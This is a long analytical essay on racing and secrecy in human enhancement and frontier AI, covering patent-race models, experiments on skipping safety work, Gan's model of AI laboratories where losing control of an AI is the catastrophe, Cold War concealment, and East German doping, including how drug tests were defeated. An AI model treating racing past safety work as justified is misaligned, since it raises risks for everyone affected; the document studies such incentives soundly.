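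The search for a molecule costs 3 a year and has a 10 per cent chance of success each year. At first both laboratories search, because a 10 per cent chance of 40 is worth 4, which is more than the search costs. Once one of them finds a molecule, the other has only a 10 per cent chance of 22, which is worth 2.2, so it gives up. The race is therefore over years before anyone has a working drug. AI speeds up the search much more than the tests, so it would speed up the stage that decides this race.

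Followers may also overtake because the leader can't see what they are doing. In a third model, a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It knows what its rival did last period but not what the rival is doing now. Firms that are level both take two steps. A firm two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to one step per period.

Suppose the leader is one step from the end and the follower is two. The prize is 20, one step costs 1, and sprinting, which means taking two steps at once, costs 3. If the leader always took one step, the follower could sprint, draw level and win half the time. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit and the leader would be sprinting for nothing. In equilibrium, both therefore choose their moves at random. The leader sprints 70 per cent of the time, even though the follower sprints only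 20 per cent of the time and otherwise gives up. Doubling the prize raises the leader's figure to 85 per cent.

As firms see each other's progress with less delay, the follower gives up sooner, until firms compete only when they are exactly level. *Preemption Games with Private Information*, by Hopenhayn and Squintani, studies races in which progress stays secret throughout and finds that wasteful duplication is likely in the early stages.

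Many enhancement races may never end, since a better adviser or drug can always follow the last one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, pointed out that AI companies might race simply to stay ahead and would still have reason to hurry, especially if the gap were small. AI companies a few months apart are in roughly that position. But a state with no serious competitor in implants could take its time if it knew that.

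### Do people race as the theory predicts?

Harris and Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), predicted that a leader would try harder than a follower and that both would try harder as the gap narrowed. Zizzo tested this in the laboratory in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and a widening gap did not end the competition.

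Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found more support for the theory of Fudenberg and colleagues. Their 94 participants ran 470 races in pairs. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 points, which cost 0, 0.2 or 0.8, and each received a bonus point if both made an effort. In the longer races, effort averaged 1.65 when players were level, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers.

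The order matches the theory, but the followers' persistence does not. In theory, a player two or more points behind stops, and the leader can then continue at an effort of 1. In the experiment, many followers kept going, even though about 95 per cent of players who started ahead won. If governments are equally stubborn, a leader can't count on its rival giving up, and has more reason to keep hurrying than the theory suggests.

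### Going faster by skipping safety work

A developer can save time by working harder, which costs money, or by being less careful. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models the choice of whether to be careful, and mentions drug companies that might depart from safe trial procedures to be first with a cure. In the model, a careful team works at speed 1 and a careless team at a higher speed, s. Two careful teams share the prize, but a careless team racing a careful one wins all of it. A careless winner then has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

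When the prize is very large compared with what the teams earn along the way, the result depends on p.

- If p is below 1 − 1/s, both teams do better by being careless, because the time they save outweighs the risk.
- If p lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), both would do better by being careful, but carelessness spreads because teams copy whoever is winning.
- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), care spreads.

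For a careless team that works 50 per cent faster, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent. So teams may keep skipping safety work even when the winner is more likely than not to lose everything.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave in such a race. The experiment paired online participants as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize.

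Players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race if they had chosen unsafe development. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had done so, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Even at 90 per cent, one unsafe choice could greatly raise a player's expected payoff. In a nine-round race between two players who are always safe, each expects half the prize plus 9 units from the rounds, or 59 in total. If one of them instead chooses unsafe development once, that player wins by half a step and expects about 99 units, even with a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. The other gets fewer than 10.

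People facing a 90 per cent maximum were no more careful than people facing 60 per cent, although the researchers had predicted, before collecting the data, that they would be. A separate test of how much participants liked gambling did not predict who would choose unsafe development either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one, depending on the statistical model.

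The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. In the fullest analysis, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both players had been safe. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were slightly more likely to make another if they were ahead. The effect of falling behind was not statistically significant unless the researchers adjusted for each player's first move. Because they found these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment needs to confirm them.

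Fear of falling behind may still be real, since someone careful who sees a rival pull ahead has an obvious reason to stop being careful. But the experiment is better evidence that people hurry when their rivals do. If one military shortens its drug trials and its rival finds out, the rival may well do the same, even if its doctors dislike risk.

### Three AI laboratories racing for a prize

In a November working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the reasons AI companies hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already shown that the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons to be safe. Gan quantified this effect with a model of the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI, would destroy what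 every laboratory stands to gain.

Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, so in Gan's main scenario a month of delay reduces the danger. Let V be the size of that reduction. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the value each loses by waiting a month, and π is the share of their total possible gains that comes from commercial leadership. κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning that lead. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a month's delay is worthwhile for a laboratory acting alone only if V is at least 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. If one rule slowed all the laboratories equally, none would fall behind and each would take into account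 the danger to everyone. A month's delay would then be worthwhile if V was above 0.25 per cent.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
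| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the reward for arriving first cuts the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91 per cent of the 69-point cut that a common rule would achieve.

That percentage depends on the order of the calculation. When Gan first made each laboratory count all the danger its research adds, removing the contest afterwards closed only 39 per cent of the gap. The two orders average 65 per cent. The result also depends on how dangerous racing is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap when Gan removes it first, 20 per cent when he removes it second and 44 per cent on average. When Gan changed other assumptions one at a time, such as the number of laboratories or the growth of computing power, removing the contest first still closed at least 83 per cent of the gap.

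If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the danger is so small that laboratories would exceed the assumed speed even without a prize. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent, but these are general estimates, and the risk in a full-speed race should be higher. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as an illustration.

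A more basic weakness is that Gan did not measure how hard AI companies compete. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, then calculated how strong the contest must be to make them do so. This assumption partly builds in a large role for the contest. Still, the calculation shows that if racing is as dangerous as in the scenario, impatience and indifference to other people's risk could not by themselves explain such a fast race.

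Gan also tested what happens if every laboratory spends 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5. The laboratories responded by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54 per cent. Similarly, if AI made it easier to predict which enhancement drugs were toxic, a hurried ministry might use this to shorten its trials rather than make them safer.

In enhancement, though, the two sides usually don't share the risk as Gan's laboratories do, because a bad stimulant in one army does no direct harm to the other. The problem arises within each side, where the officials who decide to hurry are rarely the people who take the drug.

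### What haste costs enhanced people

Haste makes it harder to find rare side effects. Suppose a drug to keep pilots awake seriously harms one person in a thousand. A trial with 3,000 volunteers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case. A trial with 300 has only a 26 per cent chance, so the drug will probably look safe. If the air force then gives it to 20,000 people, about 20 of them will be seriously harmed. Larger trials don't reveal harms that take years to appear. Klerx warned that nobody yet fully understands the long-term physical and psychological effects of enhancement, and that genetic changes could cause disorders in later generations.

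How much harm a mistake does depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. Developers can withdraw a faulty AI adviser in an afternoon. A pilot can stop taking a drug, although some damage may remain. A soldier whose implant fails may need a second operation, and a child born from an edited embryo keeps the edit. So haste does the least damage with advisers and the most with genetic changes.

An implant can also give an enemy a way to attack the person who has it. Klerx thinks opponents could exploit weaknesses in enhancement systems to disable or even control enhanced soldiers. A hurried developer can easily postpone security testing, because it doesn't make a demonstration look any better.

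Consent is hard to obtain in an army even without a race. A soldier who refuses an enhancement may disobey an order, lose a posting or let down a unit whose other members have accepted it. Klerx considers the problem of ensuring voluntary participation unsolved. Haste makes consent harder to obtain, because informed consent requires information that a shortened trial hasn't produced. A volunteer can agree to an unknown risk, but this is different from agreeing to a known one, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of heart damage.

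The harm from an AI adviser is less visible. Klerx warned that enhanced soldiers could rely too much on their new abilities and be vulnerable if those abilities failed. Suppose planners with an adviser are twice as effective as before, but after two years of depending on it they are only 80 per cent as effective without it. If the adviser works in three battles out of four, their average effectiveness is still 1.7 times what it was. But an enemy that can jam or deceive the system will save its attack on the system for the battle that matters most.

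Doctors in the kidney trial rejected nearly all of GPT-5's bad advice, but they had made their own diagnoses first. An analyst with a thousand messages to read and an impatient commander may skip that step. An organisation needs to know which kinds of question an AI adviser gets wrong before relying on it, and a race discourages people from taking the time to find out.

### If the rival is worse, or will not stop

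Supporters of a fast programme can acknowledge all these drawbacks and still argue that losing the race would be worse. If a brutal government is developing the same technology and will not slow down, its opponents may give it the lead by holding back.

Gan's model gives this argument some support. If one of the three laboratories alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. By Gan's formulas, the restrained laboratory's chance of winning the prize would drop from one third to about 1 per cent. Slowing down alone therefore does some good, but few companies would accept such a large drop in their chance of winning.

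However, a rival's refusal to stop does not always make hurrying more valuable. In the earlier example of a discovery that depends on luck, a side that doubles its pace raises its chance of finishing first from 50 to 67 per cent. If the rival has already doubled its pace, doing the same raises the chance from 33 to 50 per cent. The gain is 17 percentage points in both cases, so hurrying is worthwhile if 17 per cent of the loss from coming second is greater than the harm that hurrying causes. The rival's pace matters much more when luck matters less and the rivals are level.

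A worse rival raises the stakes, but how much depends on what a lead would let it do. A 17-point gain might justify serious risks to volunteers if coming second meant conquest, but hardly any injury if it meant that the rival's analysts worked somewhat faster for a year. The rival's officials may also believe that they are facing the worse government. If both sides double their pace, each is back to a 50 per cent chance of coming first, and the harm to their people has gained neither side an advantage.

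Coming second also has advantages, since a follower can learn from the leader's choices. Askell and colleagues note that these advantages may outweigh those of being first. They also list conditions that make mutual restraint more likely. Two of these are that a side loses little if it holds back and its rival does not, and that the rival gains little by exploiting this. Modest enhancements meet those two conditions better than superintelligence does.

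Sometimes haste is the right choice. In the model by Han and colleagues, both teams are better off skipping safety work when the risk is low enough. Delay can also harm people, and a country already at war could reasonably give exhausted pilots a drug that it would test for longer in peacetime. But Han and colleagues count only the developers' gains and losses. If they included injured soldiers, haste would make sense over a narrower range of risks.

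A government can also speed up research without making it less safe by running trials at ten hospitals instead of two, testing several molecules at once and paying for more monitoring. This is expensive and doesn't shorten a two-year follow-up, but it addresses much of the worry about a relentless rival.

Developers have the most reason to hurry when rivals are nearly level, the prize is large and luck plays little part. A clear leader has room to slow down, and a distant follower gains little by injuring its own people, since it would still be far behind. Governments often don't know their position in the race, and one that is unsure will probably assume that its rival is close behind.

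## When does it pay to hide progress, and when to reveal it?

A government that knows it is ahead may discourage an attack or win a concession by telling its rival, but this also gives the rival a chance to respond. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine will automatically destroy all life if the United States attacks. The machine fails to deter an attack because the Soviets have kept it secret.

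### Capabilities that need secrecy

Brendan Green and Austin Long, who study international security, call a capability clandestine if it may stop working once the enemy learns about it. For example, an attack through a flaw in missile software fails once the enemy's engineers fix the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has read about it. Hiding capabilities can make war more likely, because if both sides have secret strengths, both may overestimate their chances of winning.

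Green and Long (2020) argued in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state can benefit from revealing clandestine capabilities in a long peacetime competition. Earlier scholars had mostly assumed that states would always hide them. Green and Long expect the choice to depend on whether the state has another way to do the same job and on how easily the rival could respond.

| | Rival can respond quickly | Rival would need years |
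|---|---|---|
| The state's only way to do the job | Hide | Depends on the case |
| One of several ways | Depends on the case | Reveal |

A rough calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a secret way of tracking submarines would be worth 100 in a war, the chance of war is 10 per cent, and revealing the secret would bring political gains worth 5. If the rival then has a 90 per cent chance of fixing the weakness before a war starts, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9, so the state should hide it. If the rival has only a 30 per cent chance of fixing it in time, the loss is 3 and the state should reveal it. In the first case, a backup that could do 80 per cent of the job would cut the loss from 9 to 1.8, so the state should reveal the secret.

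Whether to reveal a capability also depends on timing. In the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long said that a state fighting a major war will use whatever it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix its weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. Long thinks revealing is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what the rival decides to build.

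### What the United States hid and revealed in the Cold War

According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. The Americans gave no hint of it. Green and Long find the secrecy easy to explain, since the programme would have been very valuable in a war and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness it exploited fairly cheaply.

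In 1983 the Reagan administration made the opposite choice. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, it released intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying about the attack. The release showed the Soviets that the Americans could listen to their air defence. But the Americans had other ways of gathering intelligence. New procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviets, whose air defence forces were powerful and slow to change.

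The main case in *Conceal or Reveal?* is the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The Navy was very good at this in the 1960s, and the tracking gave Washington a warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly have got any other way. American officials thought the Soviets could soon make their submarines quieter, so they kept their tracking ability secret. Then a spy ring led by John Walker, who worked for the US Navy, revealed it. The Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept the submarines close to home, where other Soviet forces could protect them.

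The Americans took years to recover some of their ability to find these submarines. In the 1980s they talked about this ability much more openly, even in testimony to Congress, because they believed the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines. One former policymaker said the aim was to show Moscow a mountain of American military industry too high to climb. Long considers the policy fairly effective.

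Two other accounts complicate this contrast. CNA's *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986), a study of official American statements about these submarines, concluded that a reasonable analyst could have inferred since 1970 that the US Navy meant to hunt them. So American intentions were not much of a secret in the 1970s, even if the methods were. A history of submarine warfare published by the Naval War College calls the years 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" for submarine hunters and the 1980s a period of "acoustic parity". If that is right, Soviet submarines were becoming much quieter just as American officials were advertising how hard it would be to quiet them. The officials' choice still fits the theory, which depends on what a state expects its rival to achieve, but their expectation may have been wrong.

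A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. French intelligence had obtained a list of the Western technology that the KGB was trying to steal, and the Americans used the list to feed the Soviets false information. Green and Long quote a 1988 CIA assessment that the Soviets knew enough about stealth to anticipate the threat but had no known system to counter it.

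Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a rival that only partly understands a new weapon may spend heavily on the wrong defence. An article in War on the Rocks cites the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as successes of selective disclosure. Their effect is hard to measure, because the Soviet Union had many other reasons to overspend on defence, and the absence of a war doesn't show that the disclosures prevented one.

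### What a rival could do with the news

Most enhancements do not fit Green and Long's definition of a clandestine capability, because they would still work if a rival knew about them. A rival that learned of a drug that reduces pilots' need for sleep, for example, would be more likely to copy it than to stop it working. In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), Green and Long and two critics debated the risk that technology will spread in this way.

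An army can reveal that it uses an AI adviser while keeping the adviser's sources and weaknesses secret. The news would surprise nobody, since both the American and Chinese militaries have shown publicly that they want such advisers, and a rival could copy the basic idea with a model it bought or downloaded. The details are far more sensitive. A rival that knew which reports the adviser relied on could plant false ones, and a rival that learned its own messages were being read could change its codes within days.

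An implant programme would take years to copy, which by Green and Long's reasoning makes it fairly safe to reveal. But implants have so far given healthy users almost no measured advantage over ordinary tools, so revealing a programme would do little to deter a rival. It would mostly cause worry, and might prompt the rival to start a programme of its own. Details of the radio link and software are riskier to reveal, because an enemy that knew how they worked might be able to jam or attack them.

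An enemy that learns about a drug that keeps pilots alert cannot stop it from working, though it could stop planning attacks for the hours when it expected the pilots to be exhausted. It can also copy the drug if it obtains a single tablet. An air force could keep the drug secret and announce only that its pilots stay alert for 72 hours, but the rival's chemists would then know that such a drug is possible.

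Sometimes a rival needs to know only that a problem has been solved. In 2026 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a breakthrough after nearly a year's work on problems related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of what followed. On 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. It set its AI agents to work on all the open ones, and about 88 hours later they had a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem.

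Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had started only after information about his work reached it. He also asked whether its model had been trained on drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into an OpenAI tool. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations. But by OpenAI's own account, a rumour was enough to start its effort. Mathematics is an extreme case because a computer can check a proof in hours, whereas a rival who heard a rumour about a drug could skip some of the search but would still have to run all the clinical trials.

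### Easy to hide but hard to threaten with

Enhanced abilities are harder for a rival to detect than missile silos, which show up in satellite photographs. Enhancement involves no test explosion, and an enhanced soldier looks much like any other. If analysts think faster, their side may make better decisions, but a rival who noticed might put this down to training, a spy or luck.

The same features make enhancement a poor threat. In *Dr. Strangelove*, an American general dismisses the Soviet doomsday machine as a trick, and a rival might dismiss a government's boasts about its analysts in the same way. The best proof would be something the analysts had discovered, such as the rival's secret plans. But publishing those plans would show the rival which of its messages the government could read, and it might react quickly, unlike the Soviet air defence forces in 1983.

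In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) discusses how much appearances matter, using the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of the two Cold War navies. Soviet ships carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked invincible. American ships were better but looked unimpressive because their missiles were inside the hull. Enhanced people are like the American ships, since their advantage is out of sight. Klerx thinks soldiers with extraordinary abilities may intimidate or demoralise enemies, but the enemies would first have to see those abilities or believe in them.

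The size of the advantage also matters. A nuclear power can threaten a particular city, whereas a state with better planners can only suggest that it would do somewhat better in a war. A rival might change its plans if enhancement doubled an army's effectiveness, but it would probably ignore a 5 per cent gain or decide to match it.

Holmes recommends revealing what a force can do while hiding the technical details. To apply this to human enhancement, an army could invite foreign officers to watch an exercise in which a small staff with AI advisers out-planned a large staff without AI. The visitors would learn roughly how good the small staff was, but not which model it used or where it failed. They might wonder whether the organisers had rigged the exercise.

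### Patents, publication and trade secrets

Firms face a similar choice, but the law gives them more options. A patent gives its holder the exclusive right to an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for a public description of how it works. Publishing a discovery without a patent lets everyone use it, but it brings the firm credit and stops competitors from patenting it later. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but it gives no protection against a competitor who makes the same discovery independently.

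Whether a company should hide or reveal its progress depends partly on what customers can see. A drug company usually wants a patent, because any competent chemist can identify the molecule it sells. Customers of an AI adviser see only its answers, so the company that sells access to it can keep its training methods secret.

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) gives another reason for secrecy. In the model, two firms race to develop a product, and each can use an old method or spend time looking for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster method can patent it and sell its competitor a licence, or keep it secret. A competitor that learns of the discovery can stop searching and concentrate on the old method. This gives it a better alternative to buying the licence, so it can negotiate a lower price.

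Suppose the old method takes 4.5 years on average, and the faster one takes two years to find and one to use. The prize is worth 100, and each firm spends 1 a year. The law also lets a firm that uses the faster method in secret keep using it if the other firm later patents it. If the firm that finds the method first licenses it, the product arrives after an average of six months instead of ten, which saves the two firms about 0.7 in running costs. But knowing about the discovery makes the competitor about 1.5 better off without a licence, so the licence fee falls by that amount. Because this loss is larger than the saving, the leader does better by keeping the discovery secret while its competitor continues to search for the method.

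If the prize is only 10, the news is worth about 0.2 to the competitor, so the leader patents the method and licenses it. Kim and Poggi concluded that firms hide discoveries when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects secret users. With weak protection, a firm that kept its method secret could lose the right to use it. *Preemption Games with Private Information* likewise finds that stronger patent rights do not necessarily lead to more disclosure.

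Rival armies have even less reason to share, because they don't sell each other licences. An army that has found a safe way to reduce the need for sleep benefits from every month its rival spends on a method that won't work.

A leader can sometimes gain by announcing its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites recent models in which a competitor gives up after learning of a breakthrough. This works best when the lead is too large to overcome. A competitor that can still catch up may speed up instead, so a firm with a small lead has more reason to hide it than a firm with a large one.

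### Reasons to withhold a model that have nothing to do with rivals

A company may withhold an AI model because releasing it would be dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and helped the software's maintainers fix the vulnerabilities. If it had released the model to everyone at once, criminals could have found the same flaws before they were fixed.

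Cost is a more ordinary reason to hold back a model. A very large model may need so many chips for each answer that a company cannot serve millions of customers at a price they would pay, though it can afford to let its own researchers use it. Testing also delays release. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is holding back a model because it is too expensive to sell or because the company wants to stay ahead, and both may be true.

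A company can also publish what a model has produced without releasing the model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a full, computer-checked proof from an internal system that the public could not use. Everyone could see one thing the system could do, but competitors did not learn how to build it.

Safety warnings have a similar effect, whether or not the developer wants it. Announcing that a model can find dangerous flaws also reveals that such a model exists. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". In Ding's model, a laboratory with evidence of a danger decides whether to publish a warning that would help others protect themselves. Its rival cannot see how advanced the laboratory is but knows that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so it may respond to a warning by speeding up. An advanced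 laboratory has the most to lose from this, so it keeps quiet more often.

Suppose 60 per cent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory it faces is at least 50 per cent likely to be advanced. A laboratory gains 2 by publishing a warning. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a government reward raises the gain from publishing to 3, laboratories publish 50 per cent more warnings, but the rival speeds up after three quarters of them.

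Nobody has shown that this happened in April. Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic also published some test results alongside its warning, so competitors did not have to guess how good the model was.

### What secrecy costs the developer

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models how records advance in fields where many people compete to find the best solution. It predicts faster progress in open fields than in comparable closed ones, because many competitors try small improvements to the current best solution when everyone can see it. When it is hidden, they have to refine a worse one or attempt a large leap. Researchers in a secret laboratory can still read what others publish, as Kokotajlo pointed out, but outsiders will not find the mistakes in the laboratory's own work.

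Requiring disclosure can also leave a group worse off. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) models a group whose members all adopt any innovation that one of them discloses. Under natural conditions, the members work harder and do better when they may secretly discard innovations than when they must disclose them all.

*Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) explains that secrecy can also protect an idea that a cautious manager would reject. Suppose an enhancement drug has a one in five chance of giving promising results in a controversial pilot study. If it does, using the drug is worth 20 to the agency, but the manager who approves it loses 10 politically. Whoever authorises the pilot study loses 3. A manager expects to gain only 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 2 from the study, which is less than 3, and so refuses to authorise it.

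A researcher who runs the study in secret can take good results to the manager, who then bears most of the blame for approving the drug. If the researcher's share of the blame is 2, the study's expected value is 0.2 × (20 − 2) = 3.6, more than the 3 it costs. The manager would bear perhaps 0.6 of the blame for the study but still expects to gain 2, so the manager does better not to ask what the researcher is doing.

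Joseph and Poznansky think this arrangement helped produce CORONA, the first American spy satellite programme, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control. They expect agencies to reject a larger share of ideas after secret research than after open research, because secret research starts with riskier ideas. Researchers can also exaggerate results that nobody else sees. Enhancement has uncertain benefits and involves controversial experiments, so it is the sort of work this arrangement would encourage.

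Small teams also cause practical problems. American "special access programs" limit information to a short list of people. Green and Long report that players in classified war games often have to take secret weapons on trust. One participant called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Very few officials know about all the secret programmes, and most of those who do are too busy to think about how they fit together. Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. This would matter especially for an AI adviser, since analysts learn when to trust it by using it. If only 20 people may use the adviser, the other thousand analysts can't benefit from it or learn when to trust it.

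Secret programmes have a harder time recruiting scientists, who build careers on results other people can see. Someone who spends five years on a secret programme has little to show the next employer. Security checks rule out some candidates, and others don't want to work for the military. Ernest Herold, a former NATO official who had also worked for IBM, said on the International Security podcast that the technology industry is used to sharing and open standards, and that some Silicon Valley companies had refused government work.

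A company that keeps its technology for one government also loses other customers. Herold suggested that it could sell to the government first and to others once the technology was less sensitive. That may suit an aircraft manufacturer, whose product stays useful for decades, but an AI company that waited two years would be selling an obsolete model.

A developer may accept all these drawbacks and still lose the secret. Herold thought, for example, that China's J-20 fighter had benefited from months of access to the computers of Lockheed Martin, which makes the American F-35. Long replied that it was unclear how much sensitive material the Chinese had obtained, and that a company that knows about an intruder can feed it false information. Companies also give away information by accident. Chapman (2025) warned in *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?* that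 start-ups keen to impress people may tell rivals too much.

Long admitted that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to include leaks in their theory. This is a serious gap, because a secret is worth less if it will probably leak. If a state expects its rival to hear about an AI adviser within a year, it may do better to announce the adviser now and gain some deterrence.

### Two choices about security research

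In November 2026 Anthropic chose to reveal new results on lattice cryptography, a leading method of protecting data against future quantum computers. It shared them with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the new attack described in the results is far from breaking the current American standards, even with a large quantum computer. Other results strengthened the case for a different type of lattice system. The panel welcomed the disclosure and expected researchers to improve the attack soon.

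Publishing the attack was fairly safe because nobody could use it in practice, and publishing it let outside experts look for ways to improve both the attack and the defences. News of the findings had already begun to leak. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague posts by employees, researchers who claimed to have seen the findings, and alarm among cryptographers.

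News of the attack might make some organisations delay switching to the new standards. CIRG advised against waiting, because a quantum computer could break the systems now in use far more easily. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the US National Security Agency in urging a quick switch.

Anthropic had made a different choice in April about the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. It announced that they existed but, as Ding notes, sent the details of unrepaired flaws through a confidential process so that defenders could fix them first. Attackers could have used those details immediately, whereas nobody could use the lattice attack. Withholding them meant that outsiders had to take the company's word for much of what it said, and attackers still knew there was something to find.

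## What happened when states enhanced people in secret?

East Germany secretly doped its athletes for more than twenty years. In the Second World War, the German army gave soldiers methamphetamine, and British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used machines to read German messages. These cases came long before modern AI, but they are some of the best evidence on what governments gain by enhancing their people, how long they can hide it, how it harms those people and whether rivals copy it.

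### East Germany's State Plan 14.25

East Germany had 17 million people and little international standing, and its leaders saw Olympic medals as a quick and cheap way to gain prestige. *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997) reconstructs the state's doping programme from more than 150 documents, including secret doctoral theses and doctors' reports to the Stasi, the secret police. From 1966, doctors and coaches gave male athletes Oral-Turinabol, an anabolic steroid from a state-owned company. Many male athletes abroad, notably in the United States, were already taking steroids. The East Germans began giving steroids to women too before the 1968 Olympics.

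One of the first athletes to take the drug was a shot-putter who was already fully trained. After 11 weeks on two tablets a day, she was throwing about 2 metres further. In 1969 she could not reach 18 metres without the drug, but with it she set a world record of 20.10 metres. A secret 1973 report compared 40 world-class throwers on and off the drug in the same way. This is fairly good evidence because each athlete is compared with themselves. However, athletes usually took the drug before big competitions, when their training should also have been bringing them to peak form.

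Manfred Höppner, the deputy director of the Sports Medical Service, gave the Stasi higher figures in 1977. He said steroids had added 4.5 to 5 metres to women's shot-put results over four years and taken 4 to 5 seconds off women's 400-metre times. Young athletes improve a lot in four years anyway, so these figures probably overstate the drugs' effect. But results fell around the world after 1989, when sports authorities began some random testing between competitions. The woman who won the Olympic shot-put in 1996 would have come sixth in 1980, nearly 2 metres behind the winner.

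East Germany ranked in the top three of the medal tables from 1972, and its swimmers won 11 of 13 events at the 1976 Olympics. Drugs were only part of the reason. According to *Staatsdoping im DDR-Leistungssport* (Spitzer and Bley, 2026), the state also tested nearly every child for sporting talent and sent the best to special schools, where they trained up to 30 hours a week.

In October 1974, a commission of the Central Committee of East Germany's ruling party approved a nine-page plan that made doping part of normal training and an official state secret. The research programme became known as State Plan 14.25. Seven ministries took part, and the Stasi had more than 1,000 informers in sport. Each year, doctors doped over 2,000 athletes preparing for international events, as well as many juniors. Coaches told children the tablets were vitamins and watched as they swallowed them. Spitzer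 and Bley put the total at up to 15,000 athletes, most of them minors.

The programme's scientists also had to beat drug tests. After a shot-putter tested positive in 1977, an anti-doping laboratory accredited by the International Olympic Committee tested East German athletes before they travelled, and officials kept home anyone likely to fail. In the early 1980s the committee introduced a test for testosterone. Athletes failed if their urine contained more than six times as much testosterone as epitestosterone, a related hormone with no effect on performance. East German doctors injected their top athletes with epitestosterone to lower this ratio. An athlete with 60 units of testosterone and 6 of epitestosterone would have a ratio of 10 and fail, but another 6 units of epitestosterone would lower the ratio to 5, and the athlete would pass. Höppner, who sat on international doping committees,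 sometimes swapped the urine samples.

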